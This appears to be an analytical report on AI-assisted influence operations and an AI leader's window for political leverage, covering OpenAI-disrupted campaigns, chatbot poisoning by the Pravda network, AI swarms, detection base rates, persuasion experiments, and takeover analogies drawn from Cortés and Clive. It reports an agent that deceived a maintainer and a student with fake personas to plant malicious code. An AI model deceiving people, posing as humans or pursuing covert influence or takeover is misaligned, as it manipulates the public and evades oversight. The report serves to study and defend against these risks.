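AI companies can read what their users type, so they sometimes discover influence operations that use their models. The table covers five campaigns from three OpenAI reports published in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August). The ratings use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6. A campaign reaches 4 when mainstream media carry its material.

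| Campaign | Likely origin | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Several countries, including a for-hire operator in Pakistan | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Criticising the US and its allies in Africa | Russia | About 3,000 followers for one page, almost none for three others; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
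| Writing posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | Russia | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
| Criticising US tariffs and technology policy | China | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Promoting a supposed institute that ranked countries' sovereignty | Russia | Few views per post; 10,000–20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The Rybar posts are rare evidence of what determines a post's reach. One user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X each published one. One post got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, while another got over 150,000 on an account with more than 600,000. Since the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, the difference probably came from the accounts' existing audiences. A better model might write more persuasive posts, but people would still have to see them.

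In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views, and the cartoons no more than 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

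That user also described a much larger effort to harass Chinese dissidents, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. View counts are a poor measure of such a campaign, because it succeeds if one person stops speaking, even if nobody else sees the abuse.

These reports cover only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and the best-hidden ones may also be the most effective. OpenAI also has its own interests, since it depends on new data centres, which another campaign in its June report blamed for rising electricity prices. But OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the low engagement, since a company that wanted to alarm people about foreign critics would have had reason to report high engagement.

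An actor with the best AI could avoid this kind of discovery by using its own model, because no outside company would see its prompts. Investigators would then depend on social media companies, defectors and leaks. Lawfare reports that detection has become harder since platforms cut back the teams that look for covert influence campaigns.

A leak exposed GoLaxy, a Chinese company that sells what its documents call an intelligent propaganda system. Goldstein and Benson published the company's papers through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the 399 pages describe campaigns meant to divide Taiwanese society. The company also profiled more than 2,000 American public figures. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says these included at least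 117 members of Congress, and The Record says all 117 were Republicans. GoLaxy denies collecting data on American officials, and its operations appear to have stayed in the Indo-Pacific.

The GoLaxy papers are good evidence of what the company wanted to do, but they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. One of its reported targets was Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. The candidate Beijing most opposed won, but he might have won by more without GoLaxy, so the result doesn't show whether the company swayed any voters.

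### The Pravda network and chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Few people visit these sites. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that their main audience is the software that collects text for AI models. A model that learns from the sites or cites them could pass the material on to users who would never read a Russian source.

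Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later asked four chatbots different questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned Pravda sites, mostly in answers to questions that reliable sources had rarely covered. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network was promoting and worded some questions as if the claims were true, so its figure is a poor measure of what happens in ordinary use.

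The lower figure suggests that the network has filled gaps in the available information rather than changed what chatbots say in general. Filling those gaps could still matter in an obscure local election or during the first hours of a crisis.

### The prospect of AI swarms

In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues, including Bostrom, expect AI to remove limits that held back earlier influence operations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate, adapt to how people respond and need little human oversight. Human staff must write every message and can test only a few versions, whereas a swarm could talk to thousands of communities at once and learn from each.

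The most plausible danger they describe is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could make a rare view look common among seemingly unconnected people, and readers would then mistake repetition for independent evidence.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the campaigns in OpenAI's reports fall well short of them. Most still relied on people to run the accounts, and the main difficulty was still reaching an audience. A swarm might solve that by spending months building up followers. But most voters who see a political message do not change their vote, which would limit a swarm as it limits lawful campaigns.

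### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Automatic detection produces many false accusations when covert accounts are rare. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are covert, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. It would flag 9,500 covert accounts and 19,800 genuine ones.

| | Covert | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
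| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Missed or cleared | 500 | 970,200 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged accounts, or about 32%, are covert. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would silence about two genuine users for each covert account. If covert accounts made up only 0.1% of all accounts, fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts would be covert.

A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the two checks would both flag 9,025 covert accounts and 396 genuine ones, so 96% of the accounts flagged twice would be covert. The second check would also miss 475 covert accounts that the first had caught. Independence is hard to achieve because members of a real protest movement may post at the same time, repeat the same slogans and follow one another, all of which can look like coordination.

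Investigators can do better by studying whole networks of accounts. OpenAI (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated uses of a model. Campaigns with few accounts are harder to detect this way because they form fewer patterns.

False accusations can also help the attacker. Schroeder and colleagues point out that someone can discredit a real critic by calling her a bot, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt what they read. A platform that announced thousands of mistaken suspensions would add to that doubt.

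### Finding the sponsor

Attribution means establishing who is behind an influence operation. Investigators can often tell which country the operators work from, but linking them to a government is harder. The operators who blamed data centres for electricity prices were probably employees of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In the campaign about tariffs, OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

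Commercial contractors make the sponsor harder to identify. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. GoLaxy grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a deputy director of that institute has chaired the company. However, no public evidence confirms that the government controls it.

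The International Burke Institute, a supposed sovereignty institute, raised a similar difficulty. It claimed to be based in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The ChatGPT users who promoted it were in Russia, but a few real people in Israel may also have represented it at conferences. OpenAI could not tell how these people were connected, or whether they knew about the users in Russia.

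A target government needs stronger evidence to impose sanctions than a platform needs to close an account, so the sponsor of a covert campaign has some protection even after the campaign is discovered. This protection is weaker for an actor with a large capability lead, because investigators can more easily identify the sponsor of a campaign that only one country or company could have run.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

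During the 2016 presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation closely linked to the government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared what 1,496 American users saw with how their opinions changed between April and the election.

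Some 32 million Americans may have had at least one of the campaign's posts in their feeds, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, most of whom already supported Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

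Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in users' opinions or votes. Their best estimate was a 0.18 percentage point reduction in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if the posts affected nobody else, the top of that range would have raised Trump's vote by about 0.16 points across the whole electorate (0.78 × 0.21). Even if all those votes had come from Hillary Clinton, his margin in a typical state would have grown by about a third of a point. That is more than his winning margin in Michigan (0.23 points) but less than in Pennsylvania (0.72) or Wisconsin (0.77), and Michigan alone would not have won Clinton the election.

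The researchers could not assign exposure at random, so they cannot rule out that some other difference between users hid an effect. They also studied only Twitter. Russia's other methods included stealing Democratic Party emails, which newspapers and television then covered for weeks. The operation gained a second kind of influence after Americans discovered it, because they spent years arguing over whether it had decided the election.

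### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

A team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Users can formally credit a comment with changing their view, and the researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI's comments earned this credit three to six times as often as human comments did.

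The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's skill, because most human commenters put less effort into their comments than the system did. The forum also attracts people who want their opinions challenged. Still, the experiment shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey when they have already chosen to argue.

According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them, and made it public in April 2025. In response, Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong" and threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

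All of that anger was directed at the researchers. Nobody appears to have asked the people who changed their minds whether they later changed them back. Research on corrections suggests that some would not have. A 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that correcting misinformation reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original, and news of an operation often reaches a different audience.

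### How voters react to foreign intervention

Dov Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016) found that the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened to help one side in about one in nine competitive national elections between 1946 and 2000. Their methods went beyond persuasion and included paying for campaigns, promising aid or threatening to withdraw it, and spreading damaging stories. On average, the side they helped gained about 3 percentage points of the vote.

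In Levin's comparison, open interventions helped more than covert ones. One reason is that a state can publicly promise a country a large loan but can pass only so much money in secret. Another may be that states intervene openly mainly where they expect voters to welcome it. Levin argues that great powers usually act with the cooperation of a local party, which can warn them if open support would be unpopular. The comparison therefore does not show that a covert campaign would do better if its sponsor admitted to it.

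Voters judge foreign interference in an election partly by whom it helps. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to react to scenarios in which a foreign country interfered in a presidential election. People were more likely to condemn the interference, lose faith in democracy and want to retaliate if it helped the other party. Even a foreign endorsement divided them in this way. Few wanted a military response, even when their own party was the victim.

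In *Foreign Meddling and Mass Attitudes Toward International Economic Engagement* (2020), Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather report a similar pattern in the United States and Tunisia, where people's willingness to trade with a foreign country, or to accept its aid and investment, depended on which side it had taken in their elections. An AI leader that secretly backed a party could therefore keep its access after being exposed as long as that party stayed in power, but might lose it when the opposition won.

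### Romania's annulled election

Romania went further than any other European Union member in responding to a suspected influence operation. Most polls gave Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO, single-digit support until shortly before the presidential election. On 24 November 2024 he won the first round with 23% of the vote, after declaring that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Ten days later the president released intelligence documents describing a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted him. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

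The documents suggested Russian involvement but gave the public little proof. Later that month, the news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to payments by the National Liberal Party, which was in government and apparently had not meant to help Georgescu. The attribution was therefore still disputed long after the court had acted on it.

The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and another nationalist, George Simion, ran with his support. The two men had together won 37% in the first round in 2024. Simion alone won 41% in the first round of the rerun, then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan by 46% to 54%. Exposure thus led to Georgescu's removal but did not reduce the nationalist vote. Some voters may have supported Simion out of anger at the annulment, which the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, and other critics abroad also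 condemned.

### A British campaign that stayed secret

Covert influence can avoid a backlash for decades if the host government tolerates it. In 1940 British intelligence opened an office in New York, later called British Security Coordination, under the Canadian businessman William Stephenson. It gave stories to friendly American journalists, worked with groups that wanted the United States to enter the Second World War, and tried to discredit politicians who opposed them. In October 1941 President Roosevelt announced that he had a secret German map dividing up South America. Many historians believe that Stephenson's office forged it.

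Roosevelt and the FBI knew that the operation's office existed and largely let it work, and its American partners already shared Britain's goals. A biography of Stephenson revealed parts of the story in 1962, when almost everyone approved of the operation's cause. The operation's staff had written a history of it in 1945, but the full text was not published until 1998.

It is uncertain how much the campaign achieved. American opinion moved towards helping Britain in 1940 and 1941, but the fall of France and German submarine attacks in the Atlantic may also have caused that shift. The United States entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war. An AI leader could probably count on similar tolerance from an allied government that shared its aims, though the leader would then have less need to persuade that country covertly.

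### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Several governments want AI-written political messages to carry a label. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Everyone in the main comparison read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than 90% of participants believed them.

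This agrees with other experiments. The American voters who discussed Harris and Trump with a chatbot knew that it would try to persuade them, and warning users that a writing assistant was biased did not protect them from its influence.

A label that names the sender may work better. In 2020 Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people videos containing election misinformation from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. A notice that the Russian government funded the channel reduced the videos' effect, but only if it was placed where viewers would see it. The two experiments used different material, so they are only loosely comparable. But the difference makes sense, because readers don't learn from an AI label who wants to persuade them or why.

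If that is right, compulsory AI labels would do little to stop covert influence. Reliable attribution might help a good deal, but it usually comes much too late to appear beside the message.

### AI that advises the target

A person under pressure from an AI could ask another AI for advice. A July 2026 incident shows how this might work, though it concerned software rather than politics. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, assigned to solve a security exercise. The agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

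A student who found the code warned the maintainer. Two accounts controlled by the agent argued that he was wrong, and he took them for people. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a safe environment, asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* quotes him as saying that he had not thought an AI could lie to real developers.

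Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and it is unsure whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. The attempt failed, but AISI says that it nearly succeeded in several cases, where stopping it depended on human vigilance. The incident also complicates attribution, because tracing the false identities would have led to a British government laboratory that never ordered the deception.

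The student could run the code and see what it did, an advantage that most voters lack. No such test exists for a claim that a treaty will weaken a country in ten years. A defensive AI could still check a message's facts, point out that five sources repeat one original, or supply the arguments that the message left out.

AI may be able to correct beliefs that others have planted. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. But these people had agreed to talk, and a defensive AI would have to reach people who see no reason to ask it anything.

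False alarms would be a problem for an AI that issued warnings unprompted. Suppose it checks 100 messages a day, one in 1,000 is covert, and its error rates match those of the detector above. It would raise two false alarms a day and catch a covert message about once every ten days. Most users would soon ignore the warnings. They would be more useful if the AI gave them only before important decisions, when an official has time to check.

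Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts, and defensive agents that openly publish corrections. They consider the agents dangerous, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. An AI swarm could also exploit the shields by filing false reports to get its opponents flagged.

A defender might manage with a slightly older model than the attacker's, because checking a quotation or a statistic is often easier than inventing a persuasive falsehood. The older model would offer less protection against messages that were accurate but one-sided, or against an attacker who knew facts the defender could not obtain. A country that bought its defensive AI from the AI leader would also be relying on the leader's product to detect the leader's own influence campaigns.

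### Size, secrecy and open advocacy

A covert campaign reaches more people by using more accounts, but each account gives investigators another chance to find the campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each account persuades ten people and independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing the whole network.

| Accounts | People persuaded if nobody interferes | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
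| 20 | 200 | 10% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | Over 99.9% |

With better AI, a covert campaign might persuade more people per account, and it would need fewer employees who could leak documents or, like the Chinese user, paste a secret progress report into a foreign chatbot. A network large enough to change a national election would probably still attract attention, but one that targeted only a few officials could remain small and therefore has a better chance of staying hidden, though even a single official who reports the contact can expose it.

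Exposure also matters less if it comes after the decision. A government can rerun an election, as Romania did, but it cannot easily undo a war or a sale of strategic assets.

Open advocacy avoids the risk of exposure and lets a state offer things it could not deliver in secret. In October 2025 President Trump tied American financial support for Argentina to the success of President Javier Milei's party, which then won the midterm elections with about 41% of the vote. Many other things affected that result, but the offer evidently did not ruin the party's chances. Open pressure can also backfire, as in Canada's election six months earlier. Trump had imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st state, and the Conservatives, whom many voters saw as closer to him, lost after leading the polls by more than 20 points in January. The Liberals had also replaced an unpopular prime minister,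 so Trump was not the only cause, but his pressure gave them something to campaign against.

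## How long political influence takes compared with building weapons and industry

Most factories and weapons take years to build. Political decisions vary much more in how long they take. Two governments have settled a nuclear crisis in under two weeks, while one round of trade talks lasted more than seven years. To gain influence before new factories and weapons could be ready, whoever leads in AI has to find decisions that can be made quickly or speed up slower ones.

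### A table of durations

The table's figure for chip plants comes from a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) tracks American data centres through satellite images and permits, and a separate Epoch AI analysis estimates lead times for very large power plants. The reactor figure is from WISE International (2025), an anti-nuclear campaign group. The weapons figure is from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US government's auditor. The remaining rows use the dates of the events.

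| Project or decision | Time taken | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 1.9 years on average | Start of construction to production, about 635 plants |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | Start of construction to one gigawatt of power |
| Very large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Estimated lead time |
| Nuclear reactor | 9.6 years on average | Start of construction to grid connection, seven reactors |
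| Major US weapons programme | Over 12 years on average | Time to deliver a capability |
| Ford's wartime bomber factory at Willow Run | 1.5 years to the first bomber, 3 to one an hour | April 1941 to 1944 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 16–28 October 1962 |
| Dayton peace talks on Bosnia | 21 days | 1–21 November 1995 |
| Change of government in Spain | 8 days | 25 May to 2 June 2018 |
| British early election | 43 days | 22 May to 4 July 2024 |
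| American presidential cycle | 4 years | Fixed by law |
| US Patriot Act | 45 days | Attacks of 11 September 2001 to signature |
| EU AI Act | 3 years 3 months | Proposal in April 2021 to entry into force |
| EU–UK trade agreement | 10 months | March to December 2020 |
| Uruguay Round of trade talks | 7 years 7 months | September 1986 to signature in April 1994 |
| New START arms treaty | 22 months | April 2009 to entry into force |
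| German reunification | 11 months | Fall of the Berlin Wall to 3 October 1990 |

The fastest political changes took less time than any of the building projects in the table, but the Uruguay Round took about four times as long as an average chip plant. Weapons programmes take the longest of all, at 12 years on average, and GAO expects that average to rise because several programmes have delayed key steps without changing their delivery dates.

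Building can also be fast when much of the material already exists. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, according to Epoch AI, by moving into a disused factory in Memphis. In February 1991 the US Air Force dropped a new bunker-busting bomb about two weeks after approving it, with casings made from surplus gun barrels. An AI leader might find similar shortcuts, particularly in software for weapons that armies already own, so building doesn't always take long enough to give persuasion a head start.

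### What made the fast cases fast

Most of the quick political changes followed an open crisis. In 1962 the United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and neither side could ignore the matter. Before the Dayton talks, Bosnia had been at war for three and a half years, NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces, and the front lines had shifted towards the territorial split that mediators had already proposed. The 21 days in the table cover only the talks. In Germany, hundreds of thousands of East Germans were moving west, which put both governments under pressure to act before the East German state collapsed.

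Few people had to agree in these cases. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each commit his own government, and three presidents negotiated at Dayton on a closed American air base. In Spain, a court ruled on 24 May 2018 that the governing party had profited from corruption, and the opposition called a vote of no confidence the next day. The motion passed on 1 June with 180 votes when it needed 176. Five of those votes came from a small Basque party that had supported the government's budget the week before. The motion would have failed without them, so an adviser who persuaded those five members would have decided who governed.

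The negotiators also had military force or money available. American warships already surrounded Cuba, and NATO was ready to send about 60,000 troops to enforce the Dayton agreement. West Germany could offer the Soviet Union billions of marks towards moving its soldiers home. Its constitution also already let other parts of Germany join, so reunification didn't require a new one.

A persuader can create some of these conditions. Secret talks reduce the number of people who have to agree, and false information can start a crisis. On 4 August 1964, American ships off North Vietnam reported an attack that almost certainly never happened. Three days later Congress authorised the use of force, with only two senators opposed. But a real attack had taken place on 2 August, the ships were already there, and officials had drafted a resolution months earlier. An AI could prepare drafts for hundreds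 of possible crises, but it could not move a fleet into position by persuasion alone.

An AI leader could instead wait for a crisis. Suppose a usable crisis arises at random in each country once every five years on average, which is an invented figure. The table shows the chance of at least one such crisis during a lead of a given length.

| Length of the lead | One particular country | Any of twenty countries |
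|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 3% | 42% |
| 4 months | 6% | 74% |
| 7 months | 11% | 90% |
| 1 year | 18% | 98% |

A leader in AI will probably get an opportunity if it can use influence almost anywhere, but probably not if it needs a particular government to change a particular policy.

### The steps AI could shorten

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took a year to negotiate and another ten months to come into force. AI could have drafted alternative texts overnight, checked each against both countries' arsenals, and helped to answer the more than 900 written questions that senators asked afterwards. But even if AI had cut the negotiation to a day, the treaty would still have needed the ten months. Much of that time went on bargaining with Republican senators, who wanted more money for nuclear weapons facilities, and on waiting until after the November elections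 to hold a vote.

The Uruguay Round of trade talks had a similar bottleneck. The talks broke down in December 1990, mainly over European farm subsidies. European ministers understood the American arguments, but they also had to answer to their farmers. More than a hundred governments took part, and an AI that could talk to all of them at once would have saved a great deal of work, but the ministers would still have had to answer to their farmers.

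Fixed dates can speed up politics as well as slow it down. The Uruguay negotiators finished on 15 December 1993, the last day before special American rules for approving trade deals expired. Britain and the EU reached their agreement on 24 December 2020, a week before their existing arrangements ended, and the British Parliament approved more than 1,200 pages of it in one day. Such deadlines give a well-prepared side an advantage, since its opponents have little time to read. An AI might find these deadlines and prepare a text that tired officials could accept at the last moment.

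Other steps depend on how quickly people come to trust one another, how often they can meet, and how long they need to change their minds. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took many hours to reach Washington, and machine translation and a direct line would have removed most of that delay. But Kennedy had used the first week, before the Soviet Union knew he had discovered the missiles, to move away from his first idea, an immediate air strike. Faster advice might have led him to order it.

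### How long AI leads last

Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 tests of AI models into a capability index, and has measured how long each top-scoring model led. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. These figures count any rise in the top score as a change of leader, including some rises too small to be statistically clear, so the real leads may have been somewhat longer.

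Seven weeks is enough for a crisis settlement or an early election, but not for any of the trade agreements or treaties in the table. OpenAI's longer lead with GPT-4 gives a rough idea of what a company can do in a year. Within three months of the model's release, Sam Altman had testified to the US Senate and toured abroad, meeting the leaders of Britain, France and India and criticising a draft of the EU AI Act. But the act did not come into force until August 2024, after GPT-4 had lost its lead, and it still placed duties on general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

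A country can hold a lead for much longer than any one company. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government has therefore had years to use its lead, but the lead is narrow. Epoch AI estimates recent progress at 14 index points a year, so seven months amounts to about eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the British persuasion experiments, a hundredfold increase in training compute added only about three points of persuasive effect.

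Open-weight models limit how long an ability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 they were an average of four months behind the best closed models, or six months if catching up means scoring strictly higher than the older model rather than plausibly matching it. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release some of their best systems. Still, a government facing an AI-assisted campaign or negotiation could probably download a model about as capable within half a year.

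If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up, which could either widen the leader's margin in capability or shorten its lead in time. If progress became ten times faster and the leader stayed four months ahead, its margin would grow from about five index points to 47, more than the roughly 33 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. If rivals sped up equally and stayed the same number of improvements behind, the margin would remain about five points, and a four-month lead would shrink to 12 days.

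Kokotajlo expects something closer to the first outcome. In his model, every project can use published discoveries, but the leader also makes more private ones than anyone else, so its lead grows as long as those discoveries stay secret. He argues that spying would not become ten times faster just because research did, and notes that the Soviet Union took four more years than the United States to build a nuclear bomb despite having agents inside the American project. In his scenario, a one-year lead falls to six months. He equates those six months to 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, and puts the lead needed for dominance at about 30 years. But six months multiplied by his assumed speed-up of 10 to 100 times is only 5 to 50 years.

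Acceleration would not change election dates, but it might cause a crisis that makes governments act quickly, since leaders who saw a rival pulling ahead every week would have a reason to skip normal procedures. It could also shorten the time needed to build weapons and industry if robots and better designs sped up construction, and persuasion would then lose some of its advantage over building.

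### Influence over what others have built

An actor that wins the support of people who have armies does not have to raise its own. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. That September, after several battles, he made an alliance with Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory. He captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror leads people to expect that everyone else will accept his rule, defeats his rivals one at a time, and gains allies with each victory. Kokotajlo estimates that 98% of Cortés's army was native. An AI might likewise need to be only somewhat better than its rivals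 at strategy and diplomacy, if it could keep using each success to achieve the next.

Critics give several other explanations for the conquest, such as smallpox, which reached Tenochtitlan in autumn 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the emperor. Smallpox cannot explain the Tlaxcalan alliance, which was a year old by then. But the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city that June, inflicting heavy losses, so the epidemic may have decided his second attempt. Portuguese commanders seized major ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without such help from disease, though they did not conquer a large inland empire.

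Weapons mattered too, because steel swords and horses gave local rulers a reason to want a few hundred Spaniards on their side. When a questioner at Kokotajlo's talk suggested that steel armour had made the Spaniards almost impossible to hurt, Kokotajlo replied that many of them switched to Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that they were nearly destroyed several times. Cortés also had to build 13 small warships. His Tlaxcalan allies helped to make them and carried them in pieces to the lake around Tenochtitlan, which took several months.

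The objection most relevant to AI is that Cortés benefited from existing local rivalries. A commenter on the talk points out that Mexico's peoples were already hostile to one another and looking for allies against the strongest local power. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades, and its leaders may have thought they were using Cortés. Recruiting them took much less skill than turning a contented Aztec province would have. Successful conquerors are also easier to remember than failures. Kokotajlo acknowledges that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions in the Americas found little and starved.

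Robert Clive's takeover of Bengal was faster. Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, had captured Calcutta from the British East India Company in 1756, and Clive had retaken it. On 1 May 1757 the company's committee there decided to support a plot against Siraj. Its agents offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's senior commanders, in return for enormous payments. On 23 June Clive led about 3,000 men against some 50,000 at Plassey. Mir Jafar and other conspirators commanded most of the enemy army, and their troops did not fight. Within a week Mir Jafar was the new ruler. The takeover took about eight weeks, slightly longer than the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index.

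Clive relied on bargaining and deceit more than on changing anyone's mind. Mir Jafar, a military commander, had already fallen out with Bengal's ruler, and the region's leading bankers wanted a change. When a merchant, Omichund, threatened to reveal the plot, the company showed him a fake version of the treaty that promised him a share. An AI could probably have found Mir Jafar and written the fake treaty sooner. But Mir Jafar also had to believe that the company would fight, and he could see that its troops were there. A leader in AI without soldiers would have to offer a foreign general something else, such as intelligence on his rivals or control of their communications, and the general would be risking his life without seeing any troops to back the promise.

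Influence can also speed up the leader's own construction. According to Semiconductor Digest, an industry speaker said that going from design and permits to the first wafers takes 38 months in the United States, while one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20. Construction explains little of this difference, since TrendForce puts the average construction time at 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. An AI leader that persuaded governments to approve sites quickly might therefore save many months per plant, as the special economic zones do in *AI 2027*.

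### When the lead closes

In Bengal, the first agreement didn't last. Mir Jafar fell behind on his payments, and the company replaced him in 1760 with Mir Qasim, who trained his army on European lines and went to war with the company in 1763. The company beat him and his allies at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which then paid for its soldiers. Its influence became lasting only after it had defeated an opponent who was catching up and gained revenue that didn't depend on a friendly ruler.

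The American nuclear monopoly, a lead that did close, lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union also tightened its control of eastern Europe during those years. The North Atlantic Treaty, signed a few months before the Soviet test, has outlasted the monopoly by more than 75 years, but its members stayed because they still wanted American protection.

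Agreements that depend on one leader are more fragile. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and it would probably have failed there if he had. His successor withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

Fixed election dates and terms of office slow political influence down, but they can also make it last. An AI's effect on opinion may largely fade within months, but a president it helped elect would stay in office for years, and a judge for longer. Reliance on the leading AI for advice might also extend its influence, until an alternative became good enough to replace it.

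A one-sided agreement is most at risk once rivals catch up. Employees with the weaker AI agent in Anthropic's marketplace did not notice that they had got worse prices. But a ministry that signed a bad treaty could check the text four to six months later with an open-weight model about as capable as the one that had negotiated against it. If this revealed problems the ministry had missed, the government would have good reason to demand new terms and to warn others. An AI leader that wanted lasting gains would therefore have to take less than its lead allowed, offering terms that would still look acceptable once the other side could analyse them equally well.
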